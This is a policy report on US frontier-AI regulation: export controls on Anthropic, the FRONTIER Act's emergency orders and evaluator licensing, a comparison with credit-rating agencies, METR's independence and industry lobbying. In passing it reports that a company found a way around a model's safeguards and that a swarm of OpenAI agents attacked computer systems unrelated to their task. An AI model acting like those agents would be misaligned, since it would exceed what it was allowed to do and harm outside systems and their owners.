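Critics from different political camps have said these decisions amount to licensing. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the controls on Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, complained in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for a licence.

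The label fits Anthropic's case better than OpenAI's. For 18 days Anthropic legally needed a licence to serve foreign users, and it had no practical way to serve only Americans. OpenAI could in principle have refused the request it received, and it described the limited preview as a short-term step towards a wider release. Refusing would have looked risky two weeks after the controls on Anthropic, but this is an inference about OpenAI's reasons.

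The government had a serious security argument. Mayer Brown reports that an American company had told senior officials about a way around the model's safeguards, and the Commerce Department's letter cited the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence services. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic had been unwilling to address the concerns (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic replied that the reported method had exposed only routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. Both sides have a stake in their account, and outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate.

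The legal basis was weaker than the security argument. Mayer Brown points out that the department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export, and that a bill to let it control such access was still before Congress. A worldwide licence requirement for every foreign person was also unprecedented. A customer of Anthropic sued to overturn the letter, but such decisions are hard to challenge because export law exempts most of them from ordinary court review of agency action.

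It is also reasonable for officials to keep their hacking test secret. If they published it, developers could train models to pass it, and foreign governments would learn which abilities worried US officials most. Those reasons do not justify hiding the rules on who must apply, how long a review lasts or how to appeal. Medical licensing examiners keep their questions secret but publish the subjects they test. The executive order did not classify the framework. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official said only that unclassified material need not be broadcast to everyone.

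### Firms with and without access to officials

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies at the August meeting, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. Companies that were not invited had to rely on press reports. They could face a complicated choice about whether to volunteer for a review whose terms they had not seen, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*.

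Suppose officials expect a safeguard that takes two months to build. Firm A hears about it at a briefing and builds it while its model is still training. Firm C finds out only when it submits the finished model, and spends about $17 million during the two extra months. The lost sales may cost it more. Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), has argued that a model earns good margins only in its first few months on the market, before competitors catch up. If that period lasts six months, and rivals keep to their own timetables, Firm C loses a third of it. Ball has since joined OpenAI, which gives him an interest in faster releases, but the calculation is the same for any developer.

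Working closely with the government does not guarantee good treatment. Anthropic says it had done so for ten weeks by the end of June, starting well before the controls. But in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, Ball says the company received about 90 minutes' warning. The best-documented harm from official discretion so far has been to a large incumbent.

Size probably mattered more to how the episode ended. Anthropic trained a new safeguard within weeks. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that the Commerce Secretary lifted the controls after the company agreed to several conditions. Anthropic also promised the government dedicated staff and significant computing power for testing and research. It is unclear which promises the government required, but Firm C could hardly have matched them.

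Many smaller developers may never face a review, since Axios reports that the framework will probably leave out companies with less advanced systems. The framework also excludes open models, which anyone can download and run. This could help their makers by sparing them the wait, but Nolan reports a worry that customers will prefer closed models because they appear to have government approval. Nobody has yet measured either effect. Publishing the coverage rules would at least let a small developer tell its customers why the government had not reviewed its model.

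### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would let developers release models without prior approval. However, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill provides for two kinds of order.

| | Provisional order | Final order |
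|---|---|---|
| What the Secretary needs | A preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk | A written finding that gives the facts and main reasons |
| Warning to the developer | Notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close | A provisional order must already be in force |
| Time limit | 45 days at most | 90 days, renewable only on a new finding |
| Challenge | A hearing, if the developer applies within 10 days | A lawsuit in the federal district court in Washington |
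| Publication | Not required, though Congress gets a copy within 3 days | Required, with limited redactions |

At the hearing, the Secretary would have to share the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it. A decision would be due within 30 days of the application. Each order would also have to include the conditions under which the Secretary would lift it, so a developer without contacts in Washington would know what to fix.

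Under the bill, courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until the Secretary issued a final one. The controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days, so an identical shutdown could begin and end without a judge ever examining it. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse, the public might never see the reasons for it.

The bill would also make these orders the only way for the government to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Any other action taken on that ground would be unenforceable. But officials could argue that the June letter relied on a different ground, the danger of diversion to foreign military intelligence. To prevent that, Congress would have to say how the clause applies to export controls.

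The emergency power applies regardless of the bill's revenue and spending tiers, so it would cover Firm C and an investor-funded laboratory that sells nothing. However, the Secretary might be slow to learn of a danger at Firm C. A very large developer's IVO must report an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours of finding one, but Firm C would have no IVO. Unless Firm C reported an incident itself, the warning would have to come from an employee, a customer or a rival.

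## Who may judge: recognising credit raters and licensing AI evaluators

The FRONTIER Act would require the largest AI developers to hire a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO), so someone would have to decide which evaluators to license. American financial regulators have made similar decisions since 1975 about credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay. Their original test was nearly impossible for newcomers to pass. Congress replaced it in 2006 with one that most applicants passed, but the same three agencies continued to dominate the market.

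### How recognition became circular

Brokers must hold capital against losses on the bonds they own. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let them hold less against bonds with good ratings from a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization". Suppose a broker must hold $7 for every $100 of bonds with a good rating from a recognised agency, and $15 for every $100 of other bonds. On $10 million of bonds, good ratings from a recognised agency would reduce the required capital by $800,000. Ratings from an unrecognised agency would not reduce it at all, even if that agency had studied the bonds more carefully. GAO's *Securities And Exchange Commission* (2010) describes how the label then spread to many other federal and state laws, investment guidelines and private contracts.

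SEC staff chose Standard & Poor's, Moody's and Fitch because investors across the country already used their ratings. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), the SEC never defined "nationally recognized statistical rating organization" or explained how another agency could qualify. To be recognised, an agency had to ask the staff for a letter promising not to recommend action against brokers who relied on its ratings. The staff looked mainly at whether the market already accepted the agency. But borrowers had little reason to pay for a rating that gave brokers no benefit, so an unrecognised agency struggled to win the customers it needed to gain recognition.

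Wide use of an agency's ratings is some evidence of their quality, since investors lose money if they rely on bad ratings. It becomes much weaker evidence once the law rewards investors for using particular agencies. In 2001 the three largest agencies faced heavy criticism for failing to warn investors in time that the energy company Enron was about to collapse, but their recognition was never in doubt.

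| Period | Agencies newly recognised | Total at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3 | 3 |
| 1976 to 2000 | 4 | 3, after mergers |
| 2001 to September 2007 | 4 | 7 |
| December 2007 to June 2008 | 3 | 10 |
| July 2008 to 2022 | 2 | 10, after two withdrawals |
| January 2026 | 1 | 11 |

The dates from 2007 onwards come from the SEC's *NRSRO Orders and Notices*. Admissions came quickly after the reform and then almost stopped.

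### What the 2006 reform changed

The Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006 gave any agency the right to apply and told the SEC on what grounds it could refuse. The procedure appears in the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative Proceedings* (2026), which concerns an application by Egan-Jones, a small American agency:

1. The applicant submits its rating methods, its policies on conflicts of interest and figures on how its past ratings performed.
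2. It adds written certificates from large institutional investors that have used its ratings for at least three years. A new agency needs ten, and a registered agency that wants to rate another class of borrower needs two for that class.
3. Within 90 days of receiving a complete application, the SEC must either register the agency or open proceedings to decide whether to refuse.
4. The proceedings must end within 120 days of the application. The SEC can add up to 90 days if it publishes a good reason, and longer if the applicant agrees.
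5. The SEC must register an agency that meets the law's requirements, unless it lacks the money or management to produce ratings with integrity, or has done something that would justify suspending it.

The certificate requirement preserves part of the old circularity, because a new agency has to persuade ten institutions to use its ratings for three years before those ratings have any official standing. Congress grandfathered agencies that SEC staff had recognised by letter before August 2006, including the three largest, so they did not need the certificates, although S&P could easily have found ten customers.

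By July 2010 the SEC had registered 10 of 11 applicants, and the GAO found that it had admitted some of them too hastily. In memoranda, SEC staff expressed doubts about whether applicants met the law's requirements but still recommended registering them. The staff blamed the 90-day limit and their lack of express authority to examine an agency before it registered. Other registration programmes gave officials more latitude to resolve such doubts before registration.

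Egan-Jones's experience suggests that those doubts mattered. In 2008 the SEC allowed the firm to add ratings of government bonds and of asset-backed securities, which are bonds repaid from pools of loans. The SEC revoked both permissions in a 2013 settlement, after finding that the firm had claimed experience it did not have in rating these securities. A test based on track record had given the firm a reason to exaggerate its record, and the SEC did not catch the exaggeration before granting the permissions.

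Egan-Jones applied again in October 2025, but the review period did not begin until the SEC received the last missing information on 14 January 2026. The SEC questioned when the firm had begun issuing the ratings, whether its certificates were valid and whether its resources were adequate. It used the full extension and refused the application on 12 August. Egan-Jones (2026) announced the refusal and said the firm expected to address any concerns. The decision came 210 days after the application was complete and about ten months after the October filing. Under the old system, the SEC could have left the request unanswered.

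### Why the market changed so little

At the end of 2023, the three largest agencies had issued 94.15 percent of all outstanding ratings from recognised agencies, down from 98.8 percent in 2007, according to an SEC staff report (2025). Their rivals' share had grown almost fivefold, to just under 6 percent, but more than half of it belonged to agencies recognised before the reform took effect. Egan-Jones, Kroll, HR Ratings and Demotech, which entered under the new test, together held about 2.2 percent. This figure excludes one entrant that a rival's parent company bought and merged into the rival.

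The total is misleading, however, because government bonds account for more than three-quarters of it.

| Class of borrower or security | Share of all outstanding ratings | Share held by the three largest agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | 76.8% | 98.9% |
| Asset-backed securities | 8.8% | 67.2% |
| Financial institutions | 7.4% | 88.7% |
| Companies | 5.9% | 86.4% |
| Insurers | 1.0% | 58.6% |

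Without government bonds, the three agencies' share of outstanding ratings falls to about 79 percent. These counts also respond slowly to competition, since a bond can keep its rating for decades. But revenue, which responds faster, was just as concentrated. In March 2024, the Congressional Research Service put the three agencies' share of revenue at 91 percent.

In 2010 the GAO gave four explanations for the concentration. Two no longer apply, namely that the reform was recent and that the financial crisis had cut the number of new securities. The other two hold up better. A rating agency needs years to build a reputation, and many private contracts and investment guidelines name the agencies whose ratings count. If a pension fund's guidelines accept only Moody's and S&P, a borrower that wants the fund's money has to buy a rating from one of them, even if the SEC has registered other agencies.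 The circular barrier to entry had moved into private contracts, which Congress's reform did not cover. Registration also became less valuable after 2010, when the Dodd-Frank Act required the SEC to remove references to recognised ratings from its rules.

Smaller agencies did better where investors' habits were less settled. DBRS, which the SEC had recognised before the reform, and Kroll together accounted for almost a third of ratings on asset-backed securities. Smaller agencies have also done well in private ratings, which an agency shows only to the borrower and a few investors. Callahan (2025) reports in *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* that small and medium-sized agencies issue more than 80 percent of the private ratings that insurers use.

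Some of that success may come from leniency. A study by insurance regulators found that smaller agencies' private ratings were higher on average, according to a Financial Times article that Scope Ratings (2026) reprinted. Fitch promoted the study and Kroll disputed it, each in line with its commercial interests. In broader evidence from 2011, Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as Fitch took business from Moody's and S&P, those two agencies' ratings rose and became worse at predicting default. The borrower usually chooses and pays the agency, so competing agencies can win business by pleasing borrowers.

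An open test therefore seems to have been necessary for new agencies but far from sufficient. It may have come thirty years too late to change the market much. AI evaluation has no equivalent of those old contracts yet, so the first licensing rules could have a larger effect on who dominates the field.

### What the FRONTIER Act would ask of an evaluator

The bill gives the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to write detailed rules for licensing IVOs. The U.S. House of Representatives text already fixes the main steps:

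1. **The plan.** The applicant describes the benchmarks and methods it would use to judge a developer's safety framework, governance, monitoring and precautions. It explains how it would prescribe repairs and check that the developer had made them, and how its methods would keep up with new technology. It also names its subcontractors and gives the technical qualifications of the people who would do the work.
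2. **The findings.** The Under Secretary must find that the applicant has demonstrated its independence from the AI industry. The Under Secretary must also find every element of the plan adequate to ensure that the models it assesses reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation".
3. **Expert panels.** Panels on particular catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons, would advise on granting and revoking licences.
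4. **Revocation.** An IVO would lose its licence if its plan proved materially misleading, if it departed from the plan in a way that impaired its work, if it lost its independence, if technology made its methods obsolete, or if it broke its other duties under the Act. It would also lose the licence if models it had verified fell short of the acceptable level. It could keep it by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate repair, and that the developer had failed to make it.

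None of these steps requires past customers, so the Act avoids the circular test that kept out rating agencies. The Under Secretary could still impose one by regulation, for example by treating years of work with large developers as proof of competence.

The finding about adequacy is the hardest part to apply. Under the bill, mitigation is acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An evaluator can find a weakness and recommend a repair, but it can't ensure that the developer makes it. Read literally, the clause describes a plan that nobody could write. Officials would presumably read it as requiring sound methods, which would give them wide discretion over which methods qualify. The licensing provisions also set no deadline for a decision, so a regulator can exclude an applicant by never deciding on its application. The opposite problem arose with rating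 agencies, when a hurried regulator admitted some it had doubts about.

Delay would also help the developers. A very large developer would have to hire an IVO within a year of the Under Secretary first licensing an evaluator with capacity to take a client, or within 90 days of becoming very large, whichever is later. If the Under Secretary licensed nobody, the duty would never begin. Firm A could escape outside assessment by lobbying for an entry test so strict that no evaluator passed. The high standard for evaluators would weaken the rules for developers, which is corrosive capture. It would be hard to detect, because a company can also argue for strict independence sincerely.

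The first licence could create the opposite problem. If only one IVO had qualified a year later, every very large developer would need it at once, and it could charge almost whatever it liked. The bill lets an IVO subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists. A small laboratory that tests only for biological risk could therefore work without its own licence, though it would have to meet the same rules on qualifications, conflicts of interest and confidentiality.

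The revocation rule gives an IVO a strong reason to report problems, perhaps too strong. An IVO that lists every imaginable flaw protects its licence, but may make the important ones hard to find. The bill relies heavily on the threat of revocation to keep IVOs careful, because it protects them from most lawsuits over catastrophes. Victims could sue only over deaths or serious injuries that an IVO caused by wilful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. Small evaluators would probably need some protection of this kind, since few could insure themselves against a billion-dollar disaster, but it removes the ordinary penalty for negligence.

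The expert panels could supply knowledge that officials lack, but some members might be an applicant's competitors, as on medical boards that working doctors control. The bill leaves the rules to decide who sits on the panels.

The GAO would report every year on how many IVOs had licences, how independent they were, whether they could meet demand and what kept others out. The credit rating law required a comparable review only once, four years after it passed. The first report on IVOs would be due a year after the Act became law, when few or no assessments would have taken place, so later reports would be more useful.

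### Anthropic's alternative: registration and self-certification

Anthropic circulated a different scheme in Congress, and Politico published it in October 2026. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the scheme's provisions for evaluators.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | A licence, after official findings | Registration with the Commerce Department |
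| Who judges competence | The Under Secretary, with expert panels | The evaluator, which certifies itself |
| Who hires the evaluator | The developer | The developer |
| Safeguard on payment | Conflict-of-interest rules, to be written | Payment may not depend on the result |
| Deadline for reporting an imminent risk | 72 hours | 72 hours |

Charlie Bullock of LawAI objected that without licensing, auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. The record of credit ratings partly supports his claim. A ban on paying for a particular result would not prevent this, because a developer could pay the same fee whatever the outcome and hire the most lenient firm the next year.

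Registration would let a new evaluator start work at once, and a small one would not have to finance a long application. It would also give officials no power to favour evaluators they already knew. These advantages would count for more if the customers wanted strict checks, as an investor choosing a research service usually does. But the developer chooses the evaluator, and much of the risk falls on people who have no say in the choice. That makes a minimum standard easier to justify for evaluators than for most other services.

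The licence would not remove the problem of payment, because developers would choose their evaluators under the FRONTIER Act too. The Act's annual compliance auditors would not need a licence or any other advance approval. They would have to show competence, and neither auditor nor developer could have a financial interest in the other.

### An evaluator with five customers

Credit rating rules show how a sensible limit on payment can restrict small firms most. An agency may not issue a rating requested by a client that supplied 10 percent or more of the agency's net revenue in the previous financial year. A client that pays $1 million reaches the limit at an agency with revenue of $10 million, but supplies only 0.1 percent of revenue at an agency that earns $1 billion.

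The SEC has sometimes exempted entrants from its limit on client concentration. It gave temporary exemptions to two agencies that registered in 2008, and later to their successors, Kroll and Morningstar, which said the limit would stop them competing with the large agencies. In March 2026 it refused an exemption to Egan-Jones, which expected its business from a single insurance company to exceed the limit. The SEC (2026) reasoned that Egan-Jones had been subject to the rule since 2007, had already broken it once according to a 2022 settlement, and had a varied enough business to manage without an exemption. The SEC also worried that outsiders could not check private ratings, whereas Kroll and Morningstar had published theirs. Egan-Jones criticised the decision and said the problem arose from one client's unusually large order, according to Bloomberg Law's *Egan-Jones Criticizes SEC Over Client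 Concentration Limits* (2026).

Almost any IVO would break a rule that capped revenue from one client at 10 percent. If five developers were large enough to need an IVO, even one that worked for all five equally and did nothing else would get 20 percent of its revenue from each. The Under Secretary would have to allow much more dependence on a single client than the SEC does, or require IVOs to have other income. Requiring other income would favour large consulting and accounting firms, which may know less about AI and may sell other services to the same developers.

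### Too few people without ties to the industry

Many qualified evaluators have worked for AI developers, and people also move between the developers and the organisations that advise governments about them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues), the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report, calls on California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. According to its author notes, one of its 13 writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its five advisers has joined OpenAI. These are only two of the 18 people, and a later job does not show that earlier work was biased. But a rule about past employment alone would miss part of the problem, since an evaluator may also be thinking about the next job.

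Suppose that 300 people can assess a frontier developer's precautions, that each assessment needs a team of 20, and that 240 of the 300 have worked for a developer or taken money from one. If the Under Secretary excluded all 240, the remaining 60 could form three teams, too few for five developers that need continuous assessment. If the rule excluded only the 100 who had left a developer in the past two years or still held its shares, the other 200 could form ten teams. The stricter rule might produce less independence in practice, because an evaluator has little reason to improve when developers are queuing to hire it, and a regulator with only three teams would find it hard to revoke a licence.

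Under a looser rule, though, evaluators might trust former colleagues' explanations too readily, and those who own shares in a developer would have a direct interest in a good report. Governments or universities could train more experts without such conflicts, but not within the bill's 180 days.

Demand for AI evaluators is likely to rise as well. Illinois will require audits from 2028, and a proposal in the Massachusetts senate would require independent evaluations every four months, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Hashim's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* mentions auditor accreditation as another step states might take. If each state accredited auditors separately, a small evaluator would have to pass several tests to do the same work.

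### The dispute over METR

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do without human help, is probably the best-known outside evaluator of frontier models. It separated from the Alignment Research Center in December 2023. Critics doubt that it is independent. In 2022 its former parent received grants recommended by Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder whose co-chief executive was married to Anthropic's president. METR also depends on developers for access to unreleased models and internal information, so they might not invite it back after a harsh report. Another worry is that a developer can mention METR's involvement to reassure the public even when METR has examined very little.

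METR's defenders can answer much of this. The grants went to the parent organisation, and a family connection at a funder doesn't show that anyone influenced a finding. METR has said it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. Donors have made it less dependent on any single source. In August 2026, METR reported raising about $71 million in commitments in six months. It has also tried to limit what others claim on its behalf. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* states that METR never meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

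The critics identify ties but no distorted result, so their case is weak as an accusation of bias. It is stronger as an argument about licensing, because the FRONTIER Act would require applicants to demonstrate their independence. METR could have trouble doing so if the rules counted free computing, former employers or donors with money in AI companies. Donations may become the most awkward of these. Anthropic has committed some of its shares to a public benefit fund whose stake rises as the company grows. An evaluator that took money from such a fund would receive no payment from Anthropic but would still benefit indirectly from its success.

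If a regulator ruled that METR was too close to the industry, a very small field would lose one of its most experienced evaluators. But exempting METR because its work was already widely known would repeat the SEC's 1975 decision.

### Developers decide what evaluators see

Even independent experts can judge only what a developer lets them test. When METR's predecessor tested GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, it could not fine-tune the model and did not have the final version. It therefore found only that an earlier version, without further fine-tuning, could not spread by itself.

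Access has improved since then, at the developers' discretion. METR (2025) reports that Anthropic supplied internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees for METR's review of a 2025 risk report by the company. Anthropic has since said that it is giving a METR team "employee-like access". Evaluators who can read internal messages and question engineers are much more likely to find a hidden problem, but they also work alongside the people they are judging, and the company can end the arrangement.

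The FRONTIER Act would turn this favour into a duty for very large developers. An IVO could demand timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and a developer that refused would risk a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The IVO would have to describe any material limit on its access in its report, which would go to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. Developers could still impose reasonable security measures, and they have reason to. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though it believed they reached nothing sensitive. Strong security costs money, so this is another requirement that small evaluators would find harder to meet.

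Employees are often the only people who know what an evaluator should ask for, and the rules on what they may tell her can be unclear. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he had been told the problem was how he communicated with it. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

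The two accounts may overlap, because a researcher whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still break a rule about what he passes on. Outsiders can't tell who was right without knowing what information changed hands and what OpenAI's policy allowed. Other employees may become more cautious with evaluators even if that question is never settled. The FRONTIER Act's access clause would help when an IVO asked for a document or an interview. It is less clear whether it would help an employee who volunteered something the IVO had not known to request.

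## What AI companies have asked for, and whether it is capture

AI companies have asked governments for licensing, outside testing, a single federal standard in place of state laws, and legal permission to slow development together. Several have also lobbied against binding rules. Some critics say the companies want rules that shut out smaller rivals, while others say they want rules too weak to restrain anyone. Testing either charge against Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture requires a record of who asked for what, and when.

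### OpenAI's retreat from licensing

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should create an agency to license AI development above a certain scale of capability and withdraw licences from developers that broke safety standards. He added that new rules should not hold back smaller companies or open-source projects. Nine days later Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, proposed licences for highly capable models.

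OpenAI made a different request in Brussels, where it pressed European officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk, according to a June 2023 report in Time magazine. Time also reported that some of the company's suggested amendments ended up in the text of the AI Act.

OpenAI's public position moved in the same direction over the next two years. In August 2024 it opposed California's SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the most expensive models hire auditors each year and keep the ability to shut those models down. The company argued that such rules were a federal matter. In March 2025 it asked the White House to override state AI laws and offered to cooperate voluntarily with the federal government. That May, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for America's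 lead in AI.

In 2026 OpenAI moved partway back. Its blueprint for a federal framework includes evaluations for severe risks, comparable transparency reports, third-party audits and a procurement gate, according to an annotated copy from the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). A procurement gate normally makes compliance a condition of selling to the government. It would work more like certification than licensing, because a developer that failed could still sell to everyone else. The annotator objects that the blueprint lists obligations without stating the earlier steps on which the most important ones depend.

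### Anthropic's requests

Anthropic has publicly asked for stricter rules over time. It supported the transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, but in June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency was no longer enough and called for rules modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Models above a computing threshold would have to undergo outside testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the others worse. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks, with protections against political favouritism. *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026) reported that, also in June 2026, the company urged Congress not to block state AI rules unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risk.

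In September Amodei went further. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argues that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. AI was increasingly building its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this at once and asked governments to require it of others.
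2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Amodei wrote that some forms of this coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) turned this into five principles for legislation: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The Straits Times article *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future AI, and that the delay could get longer.

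### Google, Meta and the investors

By July 2026, the heads of three leading developers had each published a plan for regulating frontier models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared the three plans.

| Proposal | Existing body it resembles | How it would work |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | The Federal Aviation Administration | A federal agency could block a release from its first day |
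| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | FINRA, which regulates American brokers | An industry-funded body under federal oversight would start with voluntary reviews, which could become a condition of market access |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | The International Atomic Energy Agency | A US-led forum would certify countries, companies and safety standards, using access to models and markets as leverage |

Hassabis's proposal would give the industry the most direct role, because the companies would pay for the body that reviews them. Medicine has used a similar arrangement for a century, with doctors' associations supporting the accreditor of medical schools. Federal oversight of the industry-funded body would help only if the overseers knew enough to overrule it.

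Google and Meta opposed SB 1047 in 2024. Meta argued that the bill would discourage developers from releasing open models. In July 2025 Meta also refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed.

Investors in smaller firms have mostly wanted fewer rules. Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backs many start-ups, argued in a June 2023 essay that AI executives stood to profit from a cartel of government-approved suppliers protected from new competitors. His firm later called its political programme the "Little Tech" agenda. The firm has also invested in OpenAI, so its interests are not only those of small firms.

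### What the companies have spent

OpenAI and Anthropic quickly increased their spending on lobbying, according to federal disclosures. OpenAI reported $260,000 in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, while Anthropic reported $280,000 and $720,000 in the same years. In 2025 each reported about $3 million. Meta reported about $26 million that year, though its total covers every subject it lobbied on, including privacy and children's safety.

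Election spending has been much larger. Leading the Future, a political group that favours light regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections. That month, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safety rules.

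On these figures, most of the industry's political money has gone towards lighter rules. But the figures are incomplete, and leave out wealthy individuals who fund AI safety groups and also own shares in Anthropic. They also do not measure what the money achieved, since a company may spend heavily on a campaign it loses.

### What researchers have found about influence

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how industry might capture American AI policy.

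| Channel of influence | What it involves | Experts who named it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems officials treat as important | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying and other direct appeals | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research, for example through funding | 10 |
| Information management | Controlling what officials learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Gaining deference because officials admire the company or its people | 7 |
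| Media capture | Shaping press coverage | 7 |

The experts worried mainly that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals too heavily. The first two outcomes are closer to what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture than to Stigler's entry barriers. The counts show how many experts thought of each channel, not how often companies use it or how well it works. The study predates the plans for regulation that several large developers published in 2026.

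Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for one of these channels. They collected 2,664 public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information, and used a language model to extract the evidence each comment cited. Among comments of the same length, those from businesses cited less evidence, the opposite of what we would expect if companies were overwhelming regulators with technical material. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources.

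This is useful evidence against one form of capture, but it covers only public filings. Anthropic shared its draft bill privately with congressional offices, so a study of public comments would not have found it. A company can also give officials important data about its own models without citing anything.

Other work is more general. AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* classifies the ways large AI companies influence regulation, and draws lessons from the tactics movements have used to prevent capture by the tobacco, drug and oil industries. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes fast, a few companies hold most of the resources, and lawmakers have to learn about it from those companies. These are good reasons to look for capture, but the information those companies supply may still be correct.

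### The charge that safety rules protect the leaders

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". After Amodei's September essay, he told the companies to stop pretending that antitrust law had to give way "so you can form a cartel". Erick Erickson's column *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026) quotes that remark and develops the argument.

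Erickson first argues that a large company can easily absorb the fixed cost of an audit, while a start-up cannot. He contrasts audits with legal liability, which grows with the harm a product does, and says Amodei's essay leaves liability out.

The usual reply is that most of the proposed duties fall only on the largest firms. That reply works well for the FRONTIER Act, which would spare Firm C the audit. It works less well for Amodei's June proposal, which bases compulsory testing on a computing threshold and mentions no revenue condition. If Firm C's model crossed that threshold, Firm C would have to pay for the same test as Firm A.

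Sacks's complaint about a cartel concerns the second step of Amodei's plan. Developers who agree to improve their models more slowly are agreeing to compete less, and Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent such an agreement. A safety motive may not save it. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work. Companies would therefore need the government's help to slow down together, whether they sincerely wanted to slow down or wanted a cartel. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

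A speed limit's effect on competition depends on which firms it binds. Suppose Firm A produces a new generation of models every six months. Firm B is one generation behind but produces one every four months, so it catches up after a year. If the law allows every developer only one generation every eight months, both firms move at the same speed and Firm B never catches up. If the limit applies only to Firm A, Firm B catches up in eight months. A limit on everyone would preserve Firm A's lead, but it may still be safer, because Firm B's model could be just as dangerous as Firm A's.

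A rule that requires developers to be able to withdraw a model is also much harder for developers of open models to meet, because they can't recall copies other people have made. Erickson names Meta as the competitor most exposed. In July 2026 Sacks made a related complaint about efforts to label Chinese open models as products of intellectual property theft. He pointed out that the American start-ups Thinking Machines and Cursor had both built on a Chinese model, and said Anthropic "doesn’t want to have the competition", according to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). Being unable to recall a model adds real risk if the model is dangerous, but it is a much weaker reason for a withdrawal requirement if the model can do little harm.

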